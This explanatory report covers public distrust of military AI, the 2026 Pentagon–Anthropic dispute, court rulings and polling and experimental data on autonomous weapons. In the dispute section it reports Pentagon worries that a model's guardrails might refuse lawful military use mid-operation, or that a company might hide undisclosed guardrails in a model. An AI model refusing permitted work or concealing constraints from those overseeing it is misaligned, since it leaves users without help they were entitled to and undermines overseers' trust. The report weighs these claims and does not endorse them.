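# Public Distrust of Military AI and Democratic Oversight of Frontier AI

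## What is military AI, and why did it become a public dispute in 2026?

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use, from software that predicts when a truck will need a new part to weapons that find their own targets. For more than a decade, the people arguing about it were mostly diplomats, military lawyers and campaigners against "killer robots". The dispute reached a much larger public in February 2026, when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) broke with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over what the military could do with that model. Pollsters began asking Americans which side they took, members of Congress drafted rules, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions. Many citizens are uneasy about armies and security agencies using AI to choose targets or watch people. It is much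 less clear whether that unease helps or hinders legislatures in governing advanced AI.

### From decision support to autonomous weapons

Most military AI is not used to operate weapons or choose targets. The systems that people argue about differ in how much they leave to a person. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or plans, but a person makes the formal decision. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which gathers battlefield data and identifies targets, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). An officer still has to order the strike. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, is one example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and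 it circles there until it detects a radar signal. It then dives at the source and explodes, without anyone approving that specific target.

The two can be more alike in practice than their definitions suggest. An officer who receives a few recommendations a day can look at the imagery, ask where the data came from and refuse. With several hundred a day, the same officer's review may consist of a single click. Human control, meaning a person's real ability to understand, stop and answer for a use of force, can therefore weaken even when the software only advises.

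The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous weapons, and semi-autonomous ones (which attack only targets that a person has selected), so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must rigorously test the hardware and software, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, objected that the United States could keep developing and buying them as long as it followed existing law, departmental procedure and ethical principles.

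The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander might satisfy it by approving each target, or perhaps by approving a stretch of sea and a two-hour window in which the weapon may fire at any ship of a certain type. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 revision a missed chance to clear this up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in an annotated copy of the text that the phrase had not changed and that the US government had made it central to its position in United Nations talks (CNAS, 2023).

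The directive is also narrow in scope. It excludes cyber tools, mines and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it seems not to cover a program like Maven, which recommends but does not fire. It also binds only one department, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or the border agencies, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out. A secretary of defence can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a January 2026 order from Secretary Pete Hegseth implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, and senators have since proposed rules of their own.

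### One model, many jobs

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but the product at the centre of the 2026 dispute is a frontier model, which is not itself a weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and their makers sell them to both civilian and military customers. They take in text, images or data and return text, code or commands to other software. The task a model performs depends on the request and on the program around it. The same model can summarise a travel regulation for a clerk, sort intercepted messages for an intelligence analyst and rank possible targets for a strike planner.

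*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon using commercial frontier models on classified networks, in Maven, and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for the department's staff. One official had told subordinates to run every piece of work through AI at least once before submitting it. Another complained that GenAI.mil could not access an inbox, and said that Claude on a home computer did four hours' work in twenty minutes.

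A rule for one of these uses therefore tends to affect the others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the Anthropic dispute, describes two examples. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A restriction that made sense for the general public had hindered disease experts. In 2026, a dispute over weapons and surveillance led three civilian agencies, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs, to cut off or suspend Claude within days. A legislator who wants safety tests for all frontier models, or a ban on one military use of them, will also have to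 deal with effects on other uses.

### What a legislature can do, and whom people distrust

Congress has five main tools here. It can pass a statute, which binds the executive in a way that a departmental directive does not. It can grant or refuse money, or attach conditions to it. It can question officials in hearings, order a department to report by a given date, and investigate, with subpoenas if officials will not cooperate. Legislative capacity is a legislature's ability to use such tools to learn what is happening, write workable rules and have them obeyed.

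Congress's legal tools do not guarantee effective oversight. One of the laws Hegseth used against Anthropic, which dates from 2010, allows the secretary to act only if no milder measure would be enough, and requires him to explain his decision to congressional committees. Hegseth sent the committees letters, but the district court found that they did not describe any milder measures the department had considered, so Congress learned little about whether one would have been enough.

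A legitimacy deficit, by contrast, is a gap between what an institution does with AI and what the public accepts as rightful. It can arise even when everyone obeys the law. For example, an agency has a legitimacy deficit if it lawfully buys the location records of millions of phones and uses AI to search them, and most citizens think this is wrong.

Distrust is the expectation that some actor or system will misuse or mishandle AI, and in this field it has at least four targets. People may distrust the technology, expecting a model to mistake an ambulance for a missile launcher. They may distrust the agencies, expecting officers or analysts to use a tool that works well on the wrong people. Others distrust the companies, which might put profit or their own politics before the public interest, or the overseers, meaning the legislators, judges and inspectors who are supposed to catch these failures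 and may not. The remedies differ, since better testing addresses worries about the technology but does nothing for someone who thinks the agency is the danger, and a citizen who distrusts the overseers may see little point in a new law. In the Pentagon–Anthropic dispute, the government complained about the company, while the company complained about the technology and, in milder terms, about the agencies.

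### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and had their own version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public and permitted, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, two restrictions that mattered later. These prohibitions were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor block it.

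In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. The dispute worsened in January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude played a part in the raid (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Anthropic described the question as routine, but the Pentagon took it as a threat. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts.

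On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to take Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

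The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The formal determination followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile party in a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

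### Who decides what is lawful?

The Pentagon argues that its authority comes from voters, who choose the president, who in turn commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress and the courts. It argues that a company has no such mandate and does not see the intelligence on which commanders act. On this view, "any lawful use" permits nothing the law forbids and only removes extra prohibitions written by a private firm. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The department objected to the idea that a vendor could forbid them. If one supplier could do so, every supplier could, and officers planning an operation would have to check suppliers' policies as well as the laws of war.

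Michael also had a practical worry. On the *All-In* podcast, in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported, he recalled his alarm after the Venezuela raid that the software might go down, or a guardrail might cause a refusal, during the next such operation, with people in the field depending on it. He also told the district court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Government lawyers argued, according to an account of the hearing on Lawfare, a national security law site, that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into the model to serve its private view of morality. Such guardrails would be harder to detect than a contract clause because nobody can read a trained model line by line. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute,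 Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that the military cannot plan around a vital supplier that keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and did not think it reliable enough to kill without supervision. On surveillance, it argued that legislators had little reason to forbid assembling the scattered records of millions of people when no human analyst could do it, but a model can now do it at little cost. Amodei told Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to stay lawful therefore protects people less than it seems to where the law has fallen behind.

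Anthropic also denied that it could do what Michael feared. Once a model is running on military systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier.

The Pentagon's principle seems strong to me where Congress has made a choice, and weaker on surveillance, where it mostly has not. There, "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the executive branch alone. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but a handful of its executives picked them and could drop them. An essay on Lawfare concluded that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should be writing the rules. It argued that reasonable people disagree about how much automated surveillance is appropriate and whether autonomous weapons might sometimes spare civilians, and that Congress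 is supposed to settle these questions.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two places, because the two procurement laws lead to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found the government's file "slim", since it consisted of a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had by then retreated from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and its distrust rested largely on the company's criticism in the press. Lin also found it hard to see how a firm that Hegseth had proposed to conscript as essential could be a saboteur. She held that the government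 had unlawfully retaliated against speech and had denied Anthropic a fair procedure, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court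 upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

So the judges disagreed over whether an openly declared limit can count as the kind of danger Congress had in mind when it wrote laws against sabotage and subversion. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, the date of the article. As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling against the parallel designation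 remains in effect.

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers without waiting for the courts to rule. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and the department then added xAI's Grok. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic on 27 February. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic and filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities. By September, Michael told reporters, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had switched months earlier. He said that, whatever one thought of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Anthropic's two limits no longer applied once the Pentagon replaced Claude in its classified systems, which suggests that a supplier's conditions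 can do little when the customer has alternatives.

### AI in the Iran war

The war with Iran, which began within days of the break, made the dispute more urgent. The US military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It was still using Anthropic products in the Iran operations, although it had declared the company a danger to its own systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke in mid-March of replacing those products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

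The evidence that Claude played a part in choosing targets is weaker. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). The Washington Post's sources described Claude inside Maven while Maven supplied real-time targeting and ranked targets by priority, according to McNamee's summary for the news site Capital Brief. The Italian outlet StartMag's account of the Post's reporting said the military used Maven to help strike as many as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. That figure measures the campaign's pace, not how many of the targets the software proposed or how long an officer spent on each before approving it.

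## Which military uses of AI do people accept, and which do they reject?

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) concludes that public opinion on military AI is "conditionally permissive", meaning that people are open to most uses and uneasy mainly about machines that kill on their own. The study asked about six uses, whereas a survey limited to autonomous weapons would miss most military AI. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

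*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) makes Americans look much less permissive. It gives the results of a survey that another firm, Morning Consult, ran in late February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Morning Consult called Americans "deeply skeptical of AI in military operations". The survey questions help reconcile the two descriptions.

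### Six uses in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues had each person rate six uses from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). In three of them the AI does not itself take part in killing: it finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends safe evacuation routes, or steers drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involve lethal force: the AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes, suggests attack options during combat, or runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Within each group of three, the AI does progressively more on its own. These are the average ratings that Jungherr and colleagues found in five of the countries:

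| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 | 5.50 |
| Recommend evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5.47 |
| Steer drones that disrupt communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 | 5.52 |
| Identify targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 | 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 | 5.40 |
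| Destroy enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 | 4.98 |

On average, people in all nine countries rated the autonomous system lowest and the three non-lethal uses higher than the three lethal ones. The gap between non-lethal and lethal uses was wider in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Americans' average ratings for the first five uses were within 0.4 points of each other, then fell by half a point for the autonomous system, in which no person takes part in the lethal decision.

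The paper gives the midpoint of its 1 to 7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. The error changes little, because 53 of the 54 national averages are also above 4, all except the British rating of the autonomous system. With the correct midpoint, however, an American average of 4.31 or a German one of 4.15 is close to neutral.

People can also disagree strongly even when their average rating is near the middle. Americans' ratings of the autonomous system have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1.97, about what it would be if equal numbers of people had picked each of the seven points. Many Americans must have found the system quite unacceptable while many others had no trouble with it.

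About 22% of the American sample did not rate the autonomous system, and the share choosing "cannot assess" for these uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who skipped all six were more often women, older or less educated, and they objected more strongly to machines making lethal decisions. The published averages include only people who answered, so they probably overstate support a little.

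The wording of the survey also matters. Jungherr and colleagues treat AI suggestions during combat as a use with a human in the loop, meaning that a person still decides, but the sentence respondents read does not mention anyone approving an attack. Finding supply routes, the least controversial use, is also closer to killing than it sounds, because armies often look for these routes to bomb them.

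The main text dates the survey to January 2026, but the supplement gives 28 January to 2 March. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic on 27 February, and the Iran war began within days. Some people may therefore have answered with the dispute, or even the first strikes, in the news, so the survey is only an approximate baseline for opinion before both events.

### Who supports military AI, and why

Jungherr and colleagues tested three explanations for why people differ. People might judge military AI as they judge AI in general, focus on the moral problem of machines that kill, or see military AI as another instrument of military power, which hawks welcome and doves distrust. The researchers measured each attitude with three or four statements, again on scales from 1 to 7. They then estimated how much a person's average rating of the six uses changed with each attitude, holding the other attitudes,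 age, gender, education and country constant.

Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI, with a coefficient of 0.45. This means that among people who were alike on the survey's other measures, those who scored one point higher on AI's benefits tended to rate military AI 0.45 points higher. A three-point difference in optimism goes with a difference of about 1.35 points in support, which is more than the gap between the uses that Americans liked most and least. The coefficient for hawkishness was 0.17, so a three-point difference in hawkishness goes with a difference of about half a point in support.

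Principled opposition, meaning the rejection of autonomous weapons whatever their results, had a coefficient of about zero (−0.01). Conditional opposition rests on expected harm or failure and could fade if the weapons performed well. Jungherr and colleagues measured only principled opposition, by asking whether machines should never decide about life and death without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and whether using lethal ones is morally unacceptable.

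The zero is not very surprising, because five of the six uses do not describe machines killing without human control. Someone who objects to such killing has no reason to object to using AI for evacuation routes. When the researchers examined the autonomous system alone, the coefficient for principled opposition became clearly negative, at −0.13, and the coefficient for AI's benefits rose to 0.53. This analysis was not in their preregistered plan, but it fits what the statements measure. The system they described was defensive, and they say an offensive one would probably have brought out the principled objection more strongly.

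Even so, people's ratings of specific systems do not closely match their principles. Americans' average agreement with the statement that machines should *never* make decisions about life and death without human control was 6.05 out of 7. The same sample rated a system that makes such decisions to defend soldiers against enemy units on a battlefield at 4.31. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since more people responded to the statement than to the example. But "never" is easy to endorse in the abstract, and defending soldiers is a fairly sympathetic reason for an exception.

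The researchers had expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support military AI less, but greater perceived risk was associated with more support (coefficient 0.10). They suggest that some people may reason as states do in a security dilemma, where each side arms because it expects the other to. If AI is dangerous and rivals will have it, these people may think their own army needs it too. Alternatively, a high risk score may mainly show that a person thinks AI is powerful, which would fit with also expecting large benefits.

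Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Nearly all these statements were worded in the same direction, so such people would score high on benefits, risks and support alike. This could also help explain why confidence in international rules, which the researchers had expected to reduce support, had a coefficient of 0.10 too. Ipsos removed people who rushed through or gave identical answers down a whole grid, but milder cases would have remained. If this habit affected the answers, it would have pushed the coefficient for principled opposition up towards zero and hidden some of its effect.

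Ipsos questioned each person only once, so the survey cannot show which attitude came first. Optimism about AI may lead people to accept it in the army, or people who trust the army may think better of AI because soldiers use it. Or a general confidence in government and technology may produce both attitudes. Two of the four statements about benefits concern governments managing crises and humanity facing existential threats, which are close to defence. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that everyday experience with "smart toasters" might matter more than fear of killer robots. But their model includes beliefs about AI, not how much people use it.

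The link between general optimism about AI and views on its military use also appears in other data. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026) reports an early March poll that asked Americans whether AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools, or whether the military should be able to use them any way it wants. People who expected AI to harm society sided with the companies by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to do good leaned slightly towards the military, by 45% to 40%. This poll too is a snapshot, but a different firm ran it and asked a different question.

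Differences between the nine countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and differences between people within each country accounted for the rest. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive. The sample leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, so it does not show how people judge these systems in several of the countries that have most recently used them in war or lived under threat of them.

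### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. ITIF reported that 79% of respondents said a person should always have the last word on using lethal force, and that 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. While 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, 49% would research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research.

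Support for research suggests that people do not simply reject the technology. When Morning Consult described research as a way to understand the weapons and defend against enemies who might use them, 71% agreed that the country should do it, even if it chose not to deploy them. Almost as many people were "very concerned" about other nations using AI against the United States (53%) as about weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement (54%).

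The same firm ran a second survey, of 2,200 adults, on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In this *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. When asked about requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life, 73% were in favor, and the result was the same for an almost identical question later in the survey.

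In the same survey, Morning Consult asked whether AI-run weapons should ever, in war, "decide on their own when to take a human life", and 29% agreed, while 57% disagreed. Only 12% had opposed requiring an operator's approval, so many of the 29% must have supported that rule or been unsure about it. Perhaps they want a rule but can imagine an exception, such as a missile defence that has seconds to react. The question was also clumsy, since it was phrased as yes-or-no but offered degrees of agreement as answers, so some of the 29% may have agreed out of confusion.

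Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, about three weeks into the war. In the poll, 51% opposed "the military using AI to select military targets", 36% supported it and 13% had no opinion. Americans were almost evenly divided on using AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

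Generations differed sharply over using AI for targeting. Among Generation Z, whom Quinnipiac defines as adults born from 1997 to 2008, 24% supported it and 69% opposed it. Among people born before 1946, 47% supported it and 32% opposed it. Support was also higher among men (42%) than women (29%). Jungherr and colleagues likewise found that older people and men were somewhat more supportive of military AI across the nine countries they studied, though these differences were smaller.

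Over the same days, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters a simpler question. If the military is considering a strike that could kill people, should a human have to make the final decision, or should AI systems alone have the final say? Voters chose the human by 93% to 7%. Nearly two-thirds were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Voters who had served in the military were less uneasy, but 54% were still uncomfortable and 90% wanted a human to decide.

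### Permissive or sceptical?

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the firms asking about different things. "Conditionally permissive" summarises ratings of six uses, five of which do not describe a machine killing by itself. "Deeply skeptical" summarises answers to questions about weapons that fire without a person, errors with "no human to intervene", and life-or-death decisions. People in the nine-country survey were also most reluctant on those points. An American could contribute to both results without contradiction by rating AI analysis of satellite images at 6 and demanding a human veto over every strike.

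The format of the questions accounts for more of the difference. Ipsos asked how appropriate a system was, which let people give a lukewarm 4 or 5. Morning Consult asked what the country should do and offered research without deployment as a middle option, which nearly half the sample chose. A person who finds an autonomous defence system tolerable in principle might easily prefer that the Pentagon only research it for now.

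Survey results on software that helps choose targets are harder to reconcile. Americans gave an average of 4.85 to AI that identifies "potential targets for future air strikes", yet a majority told Quinnipiac they opposed AI that "selects" targets. The first wording suggests a list for someone to check, but "selects" may suggest that the machine has already chosen. The Iran war had also begun by the time Quinnipiac called, so people may have had real bombing in mind. Because the surveys differ in wording, timing and method, it is unclear which difference mattered most. The uncertainty matters because Maven provides this kind of AI, and the military was using it in Iran.

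The demand for a human decision is much clearer, and it is not limited to war. When Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% still wanted both the AI and a human, 14% wanted a human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final call without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. In October, Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that a vast majority wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. People seem to apply to war a preference they hold about AI generally, roughly as Jungherr and colleagues argue. The medical question also suggests that better accuracy alone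 would not remove this preference, although most people are happy to have the AI's advice.

This near-consensus gives legislators less guidance than the percentages suggest. The US military already says that humans make the final decisions, so most of the 93% in the Fox News poll could believe that the Pentagon agrees with them. Under the wording of these questions, an officer who clicks through several hundred recommendations a day also makes the final decision. Morning Consult's poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation used a more demanding phrase, "meaningful human judgment", but did not explain it to respondents. The polls show that people want a person in charge, but not how much time, information or freedom to refuse they think that person should have.

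In the poll, 73% want a rule that an operator must approve lethal force. This is stricter than current policy, because Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve some autonomous weapons. On the plainest reading, the rule would forbid those weapons from killing anyone without an operator's approval.

### How far to trust the numbers

Two of the polls had sponsors with an interest in the answers. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a week before the group published its results. One of the group's questions, about surveillance, opened with "Some experts warn". Morning Consult's memo to ITIF began by describing the Pentagon as making "threats and ultimatums" against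 Anthropic. The published questions about human control also didn't ask people to weigh it against a military disadvantage, such as losing a ship to a faster enemy missile.

Sponsorship cannot explain the main result, though. Quinnipiac and Fox News have no comparable stake in the dispute, and the highest figure for human control, 93%, comes from Fox News. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly ran the Fox News poll, drawing a random sample from a national voter file. The size of the majority depends on the wording. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 57% rejected any AI decision to kill, while nearly two-thirds told Fox News they were uncomfortable with autonomous weapons. When Gallup asked in 2025 about developing such weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, 48% were opposed and, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025),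 39% were in favor. A policy that allows development but restricts use would probably find more support than a complete ban.

The polls also sample people differently. Morning Consult, YouGov and Ipsos question people online, and Ipsos, for example, uses a panel of people who sign up to take surveys for points. Firms weight their results or set quotas so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region, but they cannot be sure that panel members think about technology as their neighbours do. Ipsos covered only internet users, who may well be more comfortable with AI than other people. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, which avoids this problem, though people can still refuse to answer. A margin of error of two or three points covers only the error due to chance in drawing a sample.

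Low awareness matters most for opinions about the dispute itself. In the ITIF survey, 56% of Americans had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and only 12% had heard a lot. People who don't follow the news can still think that a person should decide who dies, but they need some background to judge whether the government should treat an AI company as a supply-chain risk, and 30% were unsure about that. Similarly, in March, 14% were unsure whether lethal decisions should involve human judgment, but 31% were unsure what the government should do if a company refused to allow its model to be used for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

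## What makes people change their minds about AI weapons?

Polls show that many Americans dislike autonomous weapons, but a survey that only measures opinion, like the nine-country survey, cannot show what causes the dislike. Researchers can find causes with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and anything else that matters. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the information caused the difference.

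*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) used this method to test common objections to autonomous weapons. In June 2022, the researchers recruited 999 American adults through the online survey platform Prolific. Participants read about a UN-mandated international force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander must choose between two armed drones. A remote pilot controls one and decides what its missile hits, while a computer program controls the other and, once activated, picks the target without further human input. Participants learned that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents, and then said which one they wanted the commander to use.

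The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of about 200, whose texts differed in only one passage. The control group's text left that passage out. Three groups read, respectively, that data from previous operations showed an equal risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents with both drones, a modestly higher risk with the piloted one, and a much higher risk with the piloted one. The last group read the equal-risk version and also read that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians.

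### Accuracy

Only 7% of the control group chose the autonomous drone. That share grew as the risk figures turned in its favour:

| What the group read about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times as high | 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times as high | 60% |
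| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times as high (could be chance) | 65% |

The odds are the share of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who chose the piloted one. The last three percentages come from applying the published odds ratios to the control group's 7%, so they are rough.

Hearing that the risks were equal probably doubled the odds because many people assume the machine has a worse error rate when a questionnaire leaves it out. The researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risks in the control group's scenario, and the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Some of the opposition in ordinary polls probably rests on this assumption, and evidence could in principle change it. But people who guessed that the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot. About a third of participants chose the piloted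 drone even after reading that it was much more likely to hit the wrong people.

The jump to 60% does not mean that most Americans would support an accurate autonomous weapon, because participants had to choose between two drones and the strike went ahead either way. Someone who wanted to ban both drones or call off the attack still had to pick one, probably the one that seemed less likely to kill villagers. The choice also magnifies small differences, since a modest gap in risk can sway many people when the options otherwise differ only in the pilot.

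Accuracy affects support for AI weapons outside the United States too. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted to the risk information in similar ways, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The type of enemy made no significant difference. This removes one doubt about the earlier American experiments, which might have exaggerated approval because many of them used terrorists as targets.

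### What officers trust

Military officers also respond to accuracy, though they care about more than that. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the officers from whom the services choose their generals and admirals. The survey used a conjoint design. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a war against a peer adversary in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Nine features varied at random, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths, the rules governing the technology and the other countries using it. Because the features varied independently, a researcher can estimate the average effect of each one.

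Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 at moderate precision, 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision, a range of a little under half a point on the original scale. Trust averaged 0.68 for AI that collects intelligence and 0.66 for AI that protects troops, both higher than for AI used in strikes. Officers trusted a system more if a person kept some control over it, if it spared civilians and friendly troops, and if it helped accomplish the mission.

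The 0.11 rise in officers' trust from greater precision can't be compared directly with the tenfold change in the odds in the drone experiment with civilians. The officers rated one technology at a time and weighed nine features, whereas the civilians had to choose between options that differed in little else. The figures therefore don't show that officers care less about accuracy. Both groups wanted precision and a person in control.

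Officers and civilians seem to respond differently to regulation. International regulation was among the strongest influences on officers' trust in military AI, while earlier research that Lushenko reviews found that the type of regulation made little difference to public support. Lushenko had expected officers to prefer international rules, partly because such rules might spread responsibility when something goes wrong. Officers who thought Congress should approve military AI also trusted it more. These officers apparently found some reassurance in outside limits, though professional soldiers might be expected to see them as a hindrance.

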